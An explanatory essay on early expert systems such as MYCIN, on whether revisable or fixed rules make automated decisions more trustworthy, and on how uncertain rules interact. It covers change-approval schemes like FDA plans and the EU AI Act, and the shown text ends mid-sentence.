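# Expert systems with revisable rules, and trust in automated decisions

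## What an expert system is and how its rules work

An expert system is a computer program that reaches conclusions by applying explicit rules taken from human specialists. Some authors prefer the name knowledge-based system. Researchers built the first ones in the 1960s and 1970s, for chemistry and medicine. By the mid-1980s companies were using or testing others to configure computers, design parts of copying machines and search for oil. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) reviewed these three projects as case studies in *Expert Systems*.

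A rule in an expert system has the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this". A rule may be wrong from the start because specialists make mistakes and disagree, or become wrong later as their knowledge goes out of date. One response is to build a revisable system, whose rules people can inspect, change, test and trace throughout its life. The alternative is a fixed system, in which either nobody changes the rules after approval or users treat them as beyond question. Which of the two deserves more trust depends partly on how rules work inside the program.

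### MYCIN and the people around it

MYCIN was a program that advised doctors on infections and antibiotics. A group at Stanford University began it in 1972 and named it after the ending of many antibiotic names, as in streptomycin. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of the builders' 1984 book on the project, describes two main parts, a knowledge base that stores rules and facts and an inference engine that applies them to a case.

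Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* gives a typical rule: if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), is rod-shaped and grows without oxygen, then there is evidence of strength 0.6 that it belongs to the genus Bacteroides. The 0.6 is a certainty factor, a measure of how strongly the rule's conditions support its conclusion.

The expert supplies the content of the rules. MYCIN's experts were physicians at Stanford, initially Stanley Cohen, a clinical pharmacologist, and Stanton Axline, who worked on infectious diseases. A knowledge engineer turns what the expert says into rules the program can use. Edward Shortliffe, a medical student who had discovered artificial intelligence in a computer science course, did this at first. MYCIN's user is a doctor who wants advice about a sick patient and usually had no part in writing the rules.

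MYCIN's builders meant it to stand in for an infectious disease specialist when none was available. A laboratory usually needs a day or two, sometimes more, to identify a bacterium, and a very ill patient cannot wait that long, so the doctor has to choose a drug on partial evidence. In a 1972 study by Roberts and Visconti, cited in the opening chapter, a panel of physicians and pharmacists reviewed the treatment of 340 hospital patients who were receiving antibiotics or similar drugs. The panel judged 13% of the decisions rational and 66% clearly irrational.

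### From a goal back to a question

MYCIN mostly works backward. The inference engine starts from something it has to settle, looks up the rules whose conclusions would settle it, and checks what those rules need in turn. When it reaches a fact that no rule can supply, it prints a question for the doctor. The technical name is backward chaining. Shortliffe, in *Details of the Consultation System*, gives the start of a real chain:

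1. The goal is RULE092. If some organism needs treatment, and the program has also considered organisms that the laboratory has not grown, then draw up a list of suitable drugs and pick the best. The engine therefore has to establish whether any organism needs treatment.
2. RULE090 bears on that. An organism needs treatment if it is associated with significant disease. Many bacteria live harmlessly on the skin or in the throat, and others get into a sample by accident, so finding one proves little.
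3. Five rules bear on significance. One of them, RULE038, makes an organism probably significant if it came from a part of the body that is normally sterile. The engine now needs the site of the sample.
4. No rule infers the site, so the question goes to the doctor.

Suppose the answer is blood, as in a sample consultation that van Melle prints. Blood is normally sterile, so RULE038 supports the conclusion that the organism is significant. RULE090 can use that conclusion to mark the organism for treatment, and RULE092 can then move on to choosing drugs. A full consultation takes about 50 or 60 questions. The sample consultation, for a 55-year-old man, ended with a single drug, gentamicin, chosen to cover four possible bacteria.

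The engine assembled that sequence of steps from the rules and the answers, without anyone writing it down in advance. When someone adds a rule, the program files it under the subject of its conclusion, and the engine finds it the next time that subject comes up. A sixth rule about significance would join the other five. The person adding it does not have to say where in the consultation it belongs. The engine normally tries all the rules on a subject instead of stopping at the first success, so their order has little effect on the advice.

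### Why the builders kept medicine out of the code

The aim of changing a program by telling it things is older than expert systems. In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1958) proposed the Advice Taker, a program whose behavior people could improve merely by making statements to it, with little or no knowledge of its internal workings. He observed that programmers mostly give a machine imperatives, a sequence of things to do, while people mostly instruct each other with declarative sentences that describe a situation, plus a few imperatives that state what they want.

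His worked example is a man at his desk who wants to get to the airport. The program receives facts (the desk is at home, the car is at home, home and the airport are in the same county) and general rules about where one can walk and drive. From these it should deduce, without being given the route, that the man must walk to the car and then drive.

McCarthy conceded that imperatives run faster and require no previous knowledge in the machine. But he argued that declaratives can use information already in the program, have logical consequences beyond what the speaker states, and depend less on order, which makes afterthoughts easier. The person adding a declarative also needs to know less about the program's current state. McCarthy had not started programming the system he proposed, and the paper leaves open how the machine would select the relevant facts from its memory. A progress report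 by McCarthy and Minsky describes work on the Advice Taker and on LISP, a new language for manipulating symbols, in which the Stanford group later wrote MYCIN.

The group had also learned this from experience with DENDRAL, a program begun at Stanford in the mid-1960s that worked out the structure of unknown chemical compounds from laboratory measurements. *Knowledge Engineering*, another chapter of the 1984 book, describes how the earliest version stored the atomic weight of carbon. The number 12 was written into a LISP function called WEIGHT, which covered several common elements, and somebody had to edit the function whenever a new element or isotope turned up. To save memory, the team had included only the knowledge it expected to need, so new test cases kept exposing gaps. The team soon moved such facts into tables that the function looked up, which made adding an element trivial. But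 much of DENDRAL's chemistry stayed in procedures, and with MYCIN the group set out to use rules exclusively.

Medicine gave further reasons to make rules easy to read and revise. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* reports that asking a specialist to "tell us all that you know" failed. The team succeeded by discussing a difficult patient and drawing out one inference at a time, which the specialists could then read and criticize as a rule. Medical knowledge also changed. Two antibiotics, amikacin and tobramycin, were not yet on the market when the team wrote its early rule for treating Pseudomonas infections, and the team added them later. The builders also believed that doctors wanted a tool and would reject an "all-knowing" machine that gave conclusions without justifying them. One of their seven requirements for an acceptable program was the ability to correct its knowledge without changing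 the code.

They did not fully succeed, because the procedure for choosing among drugs was hard to translate into rules and at first stayed in LISP, so MYCIN could not justify its choice of drug the way it could justify a diagnosis.

### One rule, changed in two places

A small rule about the antibiotic tetracycline shows what the separation buys. As Clancey (1993), who joined the project in 1975, remembers it, the rule forbids the drug for patients under 7. In the knowledge base it amounts to this:

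    IF    the drug under consideration is tetracycline
    AND   the patient's age is less than 7
    THEN  reject the drug

Suppose specialists decide that the limit should be 8. Someone changes one number in this rule and leaves the inference engine as it was. MYCIN generates the English version of a rule from the same stored form that it executes, so a doctor who asks to see the rule will see the new number.

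Now suppose a programmer had written the same knowledge into an ordinary procedure for choosing drugs. An invented fragment might look like this:

    if infection is mild and age >= 7:
        add tetracycline to the list
    ...
    if age < 7:
        use the children's dose
    ...
    if first drug has failed and age >= 7:
        try tetracycline

The age limit for tetracycline now appears in two places in the procedure, and a third 7 refers to something else. If a programmer changes only the first, a seven-year-old could still get the drug, but changing all three would accidentally alter the dosing of other drugs. The specialist who knows why the limit exists probably cannot read the procedure to check it.

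The contrast is one of degree. A careful programmer would store the limit once, under a name, and have every step refer to it, much as the DENDRAL team did with atomic weights. Bobrow and colleagues call the boundary between explicit and implicit knowledge imprecise. A payroll program, they note, contains knowledge of accounting and taxes, but in its usual form it can use that knowledge only to produce payrolls. To find out how two more deductions would change someone's tax, a programmer would have to recode the program. They also defend putting knowledge directly into procedures when there is little of it and it seldom changes, and they cite DENDRAL as an example because the knowledge it used to interpret spectra was fairly static. In their view, the case for a separate knowledge base is stronger the faster the knowledge changes.

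A rule that is easy to edit can still be edited badly. In 1975, Clancey wrote an essay asking why the tetracycline rule was so hard to understand. He knew all the words but could not see why the rule was correct. Shortliffe explains that young children's bones and teeth are still developing. The rule doesn't mention bones or teeth, so anyone revising the age in it has to get that knowledge elsewhere.

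### Changing a conclusion and changing a rule

MYCIN often revised its conclusions about a patient. It could infer one kind of infection from partial evidence and another once more results came in. A doctor who had given a wrong answer could type CHANGE and the number of the question. The program then erased its inferences, kept the other answers and reasoned through the case again from the beginning. These revisions did not alter the rules, so MYCIN used the same knowledge base for the next patient.

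Revising an expert system means adding, changing or removing a rule after the system has been built. The change affects every later patient to whom the rule applies, including some the rule's author never had in mind. Shortliffe warned that a single new rule could open an entirely new line of reasoning. The team therefore stored the answers from past consultations and ran new versions of the program on the old patients. If the new advice differed from the old, someone had to explain why.

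Different people also make the two kinds of change. The doctor at the terminal could correct a patient's age, while correcting the age limit in a rule was the job of the expert and the knowledge engineer. So a program can accept every new fact about a case and still be a fixed system if nobody is allowed to change its rules.

### What became of MYCIN

In the last of three evaluations of MYCIN, experts from outside Stanford rated treatment recommendations for a set of difficult cases. They disagreed with the program no more often than with Stanford's own infectious disease specialists. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the 1984 book, reports this result and adds that the study did not show whether doctors would use the program in practice.

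MYCIN's builders had planned to test it on hospital wards but never did. In 1978 they retired its infectious disease knowledge base, which had grown to about 450 rules and 1,000 other facts. The program needed computers that wards did not have, few doctors wanted to type answers to 50 or 60 questions, and it covered only a narrow range of infections. Funding for the medical work had run out after three years, and by 1977 the medical collaborators were moving to other work. The record therefore shows how MYCIN's rules changed in a laboratory, among the people who had written them, but not how they would have performed in a hospital.

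Looking back, MYCIN's builders summed up why the program worked as well as it did in one word, "flexibility". They meant that designers could revise earlier choices fairly easily and that users did not have to deal with the program in one rigid way. They recommended taking this principle further than they had. The builders knew the system intimately, but their explanation is a judgment rather than an experimental result, because they had no rigid version of MYCIN for comparison. The same chapter gives other reasons for the success, including a well-chosen task with several acceptable answers and a dedicated team whose work on MYCIN and related programs produced six doctoral dissertations.

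Whether revisable rules make an expert system more deserving of trust depends on three questions that MYCIN's history leaves open.

1. Can people change rules without breaking others? The builders first assumed that an expert could add a rule without looking at the rest. *Knowledge Engineering* concedes that they had to qualify this, because some experts needed to see similar rules before they could judge how strong a new one should be.
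2. Do people keep changing the rules once a system is in daily use, when the original team has left and somebody has to pay for the work?
3. Does the ability to change rules make trust more warranted, so that people rely on the system when it is likely to be right about the case in hand and hold back when it is not?

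## Arguments for keeping a program open to correction, and for fixing it

MYCIN's builders wanted rules they could correct because medicine kept changing and specialists made mistakes. Margaret Boden, a philosopher at the University of Sussex, gave a reason that applies to any program that offers advice ("Impacts of Artificial Intelligence", in Trappl and Vasko's *Papers for Task Force Meeting on Future and Impacts of Artificial Intelligence*, 1983).

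### Six computers and one choosing-program

Boden's example is an advertisement that had recently run on British television. It showed six people at six computers, each from a different manufacturer. The voice-over said that the advertiser had given each machine details of the performance and cost of all six and asked it to choose the best. Every machine chose the advertiser's. Viewers were supposed to conclude that people should choose it too.

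All six machines were running the same program, which an employee of the advertiser had written. The six answers amounted to only one opinion, because a program given the same data should reach the same answer on any machine that runs it correctly.

The author of such a program can change what it recommends by choosing how it ranks the options, without falsifying any figures or making arithmetic errors. Suppose computer X scores 9 for performance and costs £1,000, while computer Y scores 7 and costs £600. The program will pick X if it ranks by performance, but Y if it ranks by performance per pound, because Y offers 11.7 points per £1,000 against 9 for X.

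Boden's argument goes like this:

1. Someone wrote the program, so its conclusion depends on choices that a person made.
2. Those choices include how the program draws inferences and what it counts as better, as well as the data it starts from.
3. People can, in principle, challenge any of them.
4. Someone who does not know this may be taken in by the thought that "If computers choose something, then we should choose it too." The mistake matters little when the choice is between brands of computer. It could matter a great deal in social or political questions.

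In a 1990 essay she wrote that a program depends on data, rules of inference and values. Any of these may be inadequate, so "the computer says so" never justifies a belief.

People reasonably believe their calculators for reasons other than openness to correction. Calculators have a long record of correct answers, and anyone can check a sum by hand. An expert system with a good record on similar cases would also give people reason to believe it.

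The argument also does not show that a program's rules should be revisable. A shopper who finds a fault in a shopping program can ignore its advice and buy something else, without anyone correcting the program. The case for revision also depends on the claims that faults will keep turning up and that correcting them will do more good than harm.

### Why faults keep turning up

Bruce Buchanan, who had co-edited the 1984 book on MYCIN, defended the first claim in *Expert Systems: Applications in Space*, a paper about programs for space stations. He argued that outside mathematics and logic, nobody has flawless methods to put into a program. Specialists rely on training, experience and rules of thumb, and other people often challenge their decisions, most visibly in court. It would be unreasonable to expect a program that uses the same methods to be infallible.

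Buchanan added that an expert can rarely state a complete and consistent set of such rules at one sitting, so the builders must be able to add, remove and change them easily. Specialists also discover better methods, which someone must then add to the program to keep it current. He noted that MYCIN's medical knowledge was by then out of date.

Experts may also misreport how they work. Boden cited eye-movement studies which found that expert radiologists do not scan X-rays the way they say they do. A knowledge engineer who accurately recorded a radiologist's account could therefore write a rule that the radiologist does not follow.

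Expert fallibility is an argument both for allowing corrections and for keeping the rules fixed, because the expert who corrects a rule is as fallible as the one who supplied it. The corrector has the advantage of having seen a case where the rule failed, but the new rule may fit that case and few others.

In *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, an article from about 1984, Henry Thompson and the group Computing and Social Responsibility argued that faults would keep appearing even if the experts and programmers made no mistakes. The title refers to a false alarm on October 5, 1960, when the radar station at Thule, Greenland, picked up echoes from the moon and sent the headquarters of North American air defense a top-priority warning that a missile attack on the United States had begun. The Canadian air marshal in command had the warning checked, which took 15 to 20 minutes.

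Every automated system follows a specification, which describes the situations it may meet and what it should do in each. Even if the hardware is sound and the software matches the specification exactly, the system will do the wrong thing in a situation that the designers left out. Thompson gives the example of a billing program that subtracts the units already paid for from the units used and bills the customer for the difference. The rule works until a customer uses nothing more and receives a bill for £0.00. A more serious example is the New York blackout of 1965. According to Thompson, the computers that controlled the power grid all worked to specification, but the specification had not allowed for that particular combination of generator problems.

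When a billing program makes a mistake, the company apologizes and someone fixes the rule, which makes the same failure less likely. Thompson was really arguing against "launch on warning", a proposal to fire nuclear missiles as soon as computers detected that the other side had fired. After a mistaken launch, nobody would be left to fix the rule. Simulated attacks would not reveal the situations the rules had missed either, because whoever writes the simulation works from the same incomplete list. Missiles in Europe were then within eight minutes' flight of their targets, roughly half the time that the air marshal's check had taken.

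Thompson therefore objected to leaving a decision to an expert system alone when the circumstances are too many and too dependent on context for anyone to list, and people also cannot correct mistakes through ordinary use. He thought this limit was permanent ("Not now, not in five years, not ever"), but his argument covers only systems whose designers must describe every relevant situation beforehand. For those systems, it gives good reason to use revisable rules in billing but not to rely on them in missile control. Medical advice falls somewhere between, because correcting a rule about antibiotics protects later patients but not the one it already harmed.

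### Programs that nobody understands

People can correct a program only if someone understands it. In *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, Rosenberg (1980) argued that there were many vital programs that no one understood. It was her master's thesis at MIT, supervised by Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, an early program that imitated conversation.

Rosenberg describes how so many people work on a large system over the years that no small group can claim to have written it. When a fault appears, managers want a quick repair and users want the system running again, so programmers patch the code without changing the design, and the patches accumulate. She quotes Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, who predicted programs to which several programmers would independently add advice, each testing it on his own examples. He thought such a program would grow more effective,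 though the additions would sometimes make it worse and no single programmer would understand all of it.

How comprehensible a system is depends on what someone wants to do with it. In Rosenberg's example, an airline reservation system might be perfectly clear to the clerks who use it every day but opaque to the analysts who have to modify it. People can therefore know a system well enough to rely on it in normal use but not well enough to risk changing it.

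Users of such systems tend to trust them because checking the results costs too much. John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, called this a simple economic calculation, since a salaried employee cannot spend a week doing by hand what a computer does in five minutes. Rosenberg answered that unjustified dependence on the output is unacceptable where decisions are vital, as in military command. She also quotes Weizenbaum's complaint that responsibility had disappeared, leaving people no basis on which to challenge "what the machine says". On this view, the freedom to challenge a program, which Boden defends, is worth little when nobody can find out what there is to challenge. Boden also saw this difficulty, pointing out that the original programmers of an old system may have retired or died, and she asked for documentation that makes clear what a program does.

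Rosenberg's evidence consists of examples, quotations and conversations. Most of the computer scientists she talked to could name a favorite incomprehensible system, often a large operating system, but she did not measure how common such systems were. Many of her examples were ordinary programs without a separate knowledge base. Explicit rules make it easier to read what a program contains, but it is much less clear whether they make a large program easy to understand as a whole.

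### The 1989 report and its reviewers

The Council for Science and Society, a British charity that studied the social effects of technology, set up a working party on these questions, chaired by Boden. The findings appeared in *The Benefits and Risks of Knowledge Based Systems* (Sherman, Sieghart and colleagues, 1989), a 76-page book for the general public.

In *Expert systems present a moral maze* (1989), the journalist David Tebbutt lists five ways the working party thought a system could fail. Its information could be wrong, or its rules unreliable. It could go wrong on an unexpected input, which is Thompson's worry. Users might understand a term differently from the way the system uses it, and the people affected by its conclusions might not share the values behind them. Revising the rules is an obvious remedy for unreliable ones, but it does less to resolve a disagreement over values,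 because people first have to settle whose values the new rule should reflect.

According to J. A. G. Hawkins in *Book reviews* (1990), the report's thirteen recommendations ranged from education and socially desirable applications to industry standards and codes of practice. Tebbutt's *Will we let expert systems into our lives?* (about 1988) adds a proposal for legislation so that nobody would be misled or left in doubt about the nature of a system offered to the public.

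Alan Bundy, an Edinburgh researcher and member of the working party, had already drafted a code of practice for companies that sold such products. In *Raising the Standards of AI Products*, Bundy and Clutterbuck wanted vendors to tell customers what a product did, how reliable it was, what known bugs it had, what would happen if it failed, and how much maintenance it needed and at what cost. Buyers who had this information would be unlikely to think the product infallible. An association of companies would hear complaints and could expel offenders.

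*The Knowledge Engineering Review* printed three reviews of the 1989 report, all favorable on the whole. Richard Thomas of Leeds University found the recommendations sensible but often short-term, and thought the report would have carried more authority if it had ruled out safety-critical uses. Hawkins, who worked in industry, complained that it dealt with public systems, in fields such as health, education and law, and left out the private ones that would outnumber them many times over. He also wanted it to cover what would happen to British firms that did not adopt the technology when their competitors did.

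J. E. Nicholls of Oxford called some of the recommendations too tentative, too vague or too impractical, and feared that developers would ignore the warnings in the rush to install new systems. Some expert systems let the user see the reasoning behind a result, but Nicholls thought that few users could evaluate that reasoning and that seeing it would merely make the system look more correct. He offered no data on this, but if he was right, opening the rules to inspection could increase trust without making it more warranted, which is awkward for anyone who defends revisable systems.

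### The case for a fixed system

Suppose evaluators try an expert system on 500 patients and judge its advice acceptable for 95% of them. If someone changes a rule the next morning, that figure describes a version no longer in use. The new version may well be better, but the evidence that justified trusting the old one does not automatically apply to it.

How much this matters depends on how far a change can spread. Buchanan advised builders to keep pieces of knowledge as independent as possible, so that they could change or delete a program's knowledge about penicillin without affecting its knowledge about other drugs. He granted that the pieces would often not be fully independent. Boden warned that as people add rules independently, the interactions between them eventually become too difficult to control.

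Rosenberg went further and thought that almost no large system already in operation was simple enough to modify without risking unpredictable consequences. She concluded that people should probably leave a running system alone if nobody had designed it for reliable modification, and gave the federal social security program's computer system as an example. The argument from incomprehensible programs is therefore a reason to build systems that people can understand and correct, but also a reason to leave other systems unchanged.

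Programs in some subjects also rarely need revision. Rosenberg's example is MACSYMA, a very large program for solving problems in integral calculus. The mathematics behind it is well defined, little disputed and unlikely to need major changes, so a user can check a doubtful answer against the theory. This fits the view of Bobrow and his colleagues that a separate knowledge base is more useful the faster the knowledge changes.

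Another argument for keeping a program fixed is fairness, because a fixed program treats people in the same circumstances alike. For example, a welfare office might use an expert system to decide claims, and somebody might change its income limit in April. Two people with the same income and family circumstances could then get different decisions, with one receiving the benefit and the other refused, because one applied in March and the other in May.

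According to Rosenberg, the designers of the Bank of America's computer system discovered in the late 1960s that no organized set of rules covered all of banking. Staff handled many unusual transactions case by case and could take a client's circumstances into account. Computerization forced the bank to adopt explicit rules and discouraged personal decisions. Rosenberg regrets the loss of leniency, but customers to whom the staff had never been lenient might have welcomed the rules.

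People also plan around rules. Someone on benefits who is offered extra hours of work needs to know which income limit will apply next month. If officials can change the limit at any time, publishing it does little to help people plan, even when every change is an improvement.

People also revise rules for reasons other than improving them. The employee who wrote the choosing-program in Boden's advertisement could have rewritten it as soon as it favored a competitor's machine. Making a rule unchangeable at least prevents this.

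### Records, retests and dates

Defenders of revisable rules can answer many of the objections to them with ordinary record-keeping. A version record stores every version of the rules, along with who changed what, when and why. Each decision is stored with the number of the version that produced it, so anyone can look up which rules were used in a case and which test results apply to them.

Rosenberg discusses a lecture at MIT in which Butler Lampson, a researcher at Xerox, proposed something similar. He wanted to track every edit to a program's code explicitly so that people could work out what was going on. She thought his concern was valid but his remedy was too narrow, because a computer system includes its users and the circumstances in which they use it. A perfect record of MYCIN's rules, for example, would not have revealed that doctors had started consulting it about a kind of patient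 its builders had never considered. Such a record also preserves evidence about the old version without supplying any about the new one.

Someone has to test the program again after a rule is changed. Suppose specialists raise the age limit in MYCIN's tetracycline rule from 7 to 8 and rerun the program on its stored patients. The advice may now differ for seven-year-olds for whom tetracycline was being considered. If it also differs for a 40-year-old, something has gone wrong. Rerunning the program takes far less work than a new trial and catches many accidental errors.

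But if the stored cases include no seven-year-old, the rerun will show no differences, whether or not the change is safe for the children it affects. Stored cases also cannot establish that 8 is the right limit, because that depends on children's bones and teeth. Thompson's objection to simulation applies too, since a situation that nobody foresaw is likely to be missing from both the rules and the tests. Retesting is therefore better at detecting damage to what already worked than at showing that a change is correct.

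Effective dates help with fairness and planning. If every rule has one and the welfare office announces changes in advance, claimants know which limit applies to them, and everyone who applies in the same period faces the same limit.

Whether the program was right to treat the March and May claimants differently depends on why the rule changed. If the legislature lowered the income limit from April, the claimants came under different laws, and the program was right. If the office instead discovered in April that its program had misread the law from the start, the March claimant received a wrong decision. A permanent rule would have treated both claimants alike, but both decisions would have been wrong. Dating the correction doesn't repair the March decision, so the office has to reopen the old cases, which it can find if it kept a version record.

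So records, retests and dates address most of the arguments for keeping a program fixed when mistakes are reversible, changes are few enough to test and somebody pays for the work. They are much less adequate when a proper test is impossible or takes longer than the interval between changes. They also don't settle who may change the rules. A record will show that the advertiser's employee rewrote the choosing-program, but this helps only if someone is allowed to read the record and is in a position to object.

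Much of the case for keeping a program fixed is an objection to frequent change, but a program can be open to revision without changing often. A welfare office could accept challenges to its rules all year and issue a new version only in January, except when it had to correct an urgent fault. The program would then be stable between releases, as testing, equal treatment and planning require.

A company could also alter its program every night while customers treat each answer as final and have no way to report a mistake. For those customers, the program is in effect fixed. Boden's argument requires that people be able to challenge a program and get it corrected, however often or rarely they do so. Whether the people affected can do this in practice depends partly on their legal rights to contest decisions.

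### Approving changes in advance

Regulators face the same choice when they approve a product that its maker plans to keep changing. If they approve only one version, each improvement needs a new application, which gives manufacturers a reason to leave known faults unfixed. Approving all future versions avoids this, but the original tests then provide little evidence about how the changed product works.

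The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has worked out a compromise for medical devices that use artificial intelligence. It calls this a predetermined change control plan. The agency floated the idea in a 2019 discussion paper, published a draft in April 2023 and issued final guidance in December 2024, followed by another final edition in August 2025. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts:

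- The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them so that the device stays safe and effective for the people it is meant for.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and says how the manufacturer will limit the risks.

FDA asks for the same three things in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The agency reviews the plan together with the device. The lawyers Brown and Szewczyk explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025) that the manufacturer can then make the covered changes without a new marketing application for each, but that some other modifications still require one. The guidance consists of recommendations, so manufacturers may satisfy the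 law in another way.

The agency mainly has in mind software that learns from data, but the scheme would also suit hand-written rules. A hypothetical plan for a program like MYCIN might let specialists change the age limits for drugs already in the knowledge base. The protocol might require them to rerun the program on stored patient cases, test it on new cases with ages close to the changed limit, and have a physician review every recommendation that changed. The impact assessment would cover risks such as a mistyped number denying a child the only drug that works. The plan would not cover adding a new drug.

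The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes a similar distinction with the term "substantial modification". This is a change made after a system has gone on sale or into service that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. A high-risk system, such as one that helps a public authority decide who is eligible for essential benefits, needs a new assessment after such a change. If a high-risk system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider specified at the first assessment do not count as substantial. Under the 2024 text, most duties for high-risk systems were to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

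Under both schemes, approval covers a tested version and a set of changes described in advance. This allows for revision without making it constant, and it suits improvements the manufacturer can foresee. It helps less with the faults Thompson wrote about. For example, nobody would have listed "ignore the moon" among the planned changes to a missile warning system. Correcting such a fault may mean going back to the regulator, and in the meantime someone has to decide whether the program should stay in use.

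## What logic shows about changing one rule among many

A regulator who approves changes in advance has to judge what each one will do to the whole program. This can be hard even in an expert system, where the rules are separate statements, because several rules often bear on the same conclusion and adding one can change what the others lead to. MYCIN's arithmetic is a simple example.

### How weak rules add up

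MYCIN's certainty factors run from −1 to 1. A positive factor means a rule's conditions increase belief in its conclusion, and a negative factor means they reduce it. The number measures a change in belief and is not a probability. Roughly speaking, a factor of 0.6 closes 60% of the gap between the previous belief and certainty, so a doctor who had thought the conclusion 50% likely would now think it 80% likely.

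If two rules with positive factors x and y support the same conclusion, MYCIN combines them like this:

    x + y(1 − x)

The first rule leaves a gap of 1 − x, and the second closes a fraction y of it. The order makes no difference.

MYCIN ignores a possible cause of infection unless its total exceeds 0.2, a threshold the builders chose to spare doctors questions about remote possibilities. *Major Lessons from This Work* gives the example of two rules that each support Streptococcus with a factor of 0.1:

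    0.1 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.19

This is just too little, so MYCIN leaves Streptococcus off its list. Suppose a specialist now adds a third rule, also with a factor of 0.1:

    0.19 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.19) = 0.271

If a patient meets the conditions of all three rules, MYCIN now considers Streptococcus and may recommend a drug to cover it. If a patient meets the conditions of only one old rule and the new one, the total is 0.19 and nothing changes. The specialist therefore cannot tell what the new rule will do by reading only that rule.

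Enough weak rules can also produce near-certainty. Eleven rules with factors of 0.2 give a combined factor of 0.91. MYCIN's builders knew about this. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* says that it never became a serious problem in infectious disease, but that other subjects might need a different formula.

Evidence against a conclusion caused more trouble. MYCIN originally added up the support for a conclusion and the opposition to it, then subtracted the opposition from the support. Eight or nine favorable rules might bring the support to 0.999, but a single opposing rule with a factor of 0.8 then reduced the result to 0.199, below the threshold. This sometimes led the program to wrong conclusions. In about 1977 van Melle changed the formula so that the same rules gave about 0.99. The new formula changed the program's answers wherever strong evidence conflicted, even though nobody had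 edited a rule.

### Evidence that counts twice

The formula assumes that each rule contributes something new. Imagine that one specialist writes a rule that a high fever supports the conclusion that an infection is severe, with a factor of 0.6. Another later adds a rule that a temperature above 39°C supports it, also with 0.6. A single thermometer reading satisfies both rules:

    0.6 + 0.6 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.84

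The patient supplied one piece of evidence, which each specialist thought was worth 0.6. Each rule is reasonable on its own, and the mistake comes from having both.

William Clancey found a less obvious case in March 1976, when he tried to write rules for deciding whether to carry an umbrella. A forecast of a 20% chance of rain and a cloudy sky each supported rain with a factor of 0.1. Summer counted against rain with a factor of −0.9. On a cloudy summer day with that forecast, MYCIN's formula at the time gave −0.71, but Clancey's own judgment was 0.5. He gave clouds and a forecast of rain much more weight in summer, when he expected neither. He had believed all three rules when he considered them separately. He admitted in his memo that he had long assumed that "because a rule looks like a discrete object it is necessarily modular."

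Clancey wrote the memo during an argument over new meningitis rules written by the physician Victor Yu. Yu had given many of the rules factors of 0.2 or less and relied on them to add up. Jan Aikins, a teammate, wondered whether a doctor in Boston could add a rule without harming the system. Yu replied that adding rules was easy but justifying them was not, especially once the program started recommending the wrong treatment. He thought the Boston doctor would do better with his rules than with MYCIN's older ones, because he had set reference points for how strong each factor should be. Even in Yu's more hopeful view, a newcomer had to know how the existing author used the scale.

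### Why uncertain rules depend on their neighbors

Heckerman and Horvitz (2013) turned this difficulty into a general argument in *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems*, a reissue of their 1986 workshop paper. They distinguished two senses in which people called rules modular. Rules are syntactically modular if the program still runs after someone adds or deletes one without rewriting the others. They are semantically modular if the other rules also remain correct. MYCIN's rules are syntactically modular by design, and its builders had hoped they would be semantically modular too.

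Rules that hold with certainty usually have both. For example, if two lines are parallel, they do not intersect, and adding another rule about geometry will not make that less true unless the new rule contradicts it outright.

Uncertain rules behave differently, as a puzzle about urns shows. A person draws balls, without putting them back, from one of two equally likely urns. The dark urn contains two black balls and one white, and the light urn contains two white and one black. How strongly does a black ball on the second draw support the dark urn?

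- If the first ball was black, the second settles the matter, because the light urn has only one black ball. The probability of the dark urn rises from 2/3 to 1.
- If the first ball was white, the second black ball raises that probability only from 1/3 to 1/2.

No single number is right in both cases for the rule "if the second ball is black, conclude that the urn is dark". Semantic modularity requires the factor to be the same whatever else is known. Heckerman and Horvitz state that this holds only if the pieces of evidence are independent of each other both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. With two urns, putting each ball back after drawing it would meet this condition.

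It fails again with a third urn, even if the person puts the balls back. Suppose one urn is half black and half white, one is all white, and one is all black. A black ball on the first draw doesn't change the probability that the urn is mixed, but a black ball after a white one proves that it is. This happens because "not the mixed urn" covers two possibilities, and the first draw changes their relative probabilities. Most diagnoses also involve more than two possible answers, and MYCIN's list of organisms had 120 names.

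A similar problem arises when one piece of evidence has several possible causes. In a story Heckerman and Horvitz borrow from Kim and Pearl, a neighbor phones Mr. Holmes to say that his burglar alarm is ringing. The call suggests a burglary until Holmes hears a radio report of an earthquake that could have set off the alarm. The right strength for a rule from alarm to burglary therefore depends on what Holmes knows about earthquakes.

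Even when the evidence is independent, some of the certainty factor's problems remain, according to *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence* (2014). Suppose an infection has an even chance of being bacterial, and two independent tests each double the odds. The first raises the probability from 1/2 to 2/3, which closes a third of the gap to certainty. The second raises it from 2/3 to 4/5, which closes two fifths of the remaining gap. The tests are equally informative, but under MYCIN's original definition each test's factor would depend on whether it came first or second.

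These are objections of principle, and how much harm the errors do is a separate question. In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper reran ten meningitis cases after rounding every rule's certainty factor to a coarser scale. With only 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 allowed, MYCIN listed different organisms in five cases but changed the treatment in only one. With only 0, 1/2 and 1, the organisms changed in nine cases and the treatment in three. The effect on treatment was probably limited because one drug often covers several organisms and most of MYCIN's conclusions came from a single rule.

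The experiment suggests that specialists did not need to worry about whether a factor should be 0.7 or 0.8. It is much weaker evidence that they could add rules safely, because Clancey and Cooper rounded the numbers in existing rules and did not add new rules that reused the same evidence.

### The MYCIN team's partial remedies

MYCIN's builders allowed rules to overlap, even though forbidding overlap would have prevented double counting, because they also wanted the program to cope with missing information. A fever and a high white cell count both indicate how severe an infection is. If the laboratory has not yet counted the white cells, the program can still use a rule about fever to assess severity. But when both results are available, nothing in the program stops it from counting their shared information twice.

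The builders tried to control the overlap in four ways:

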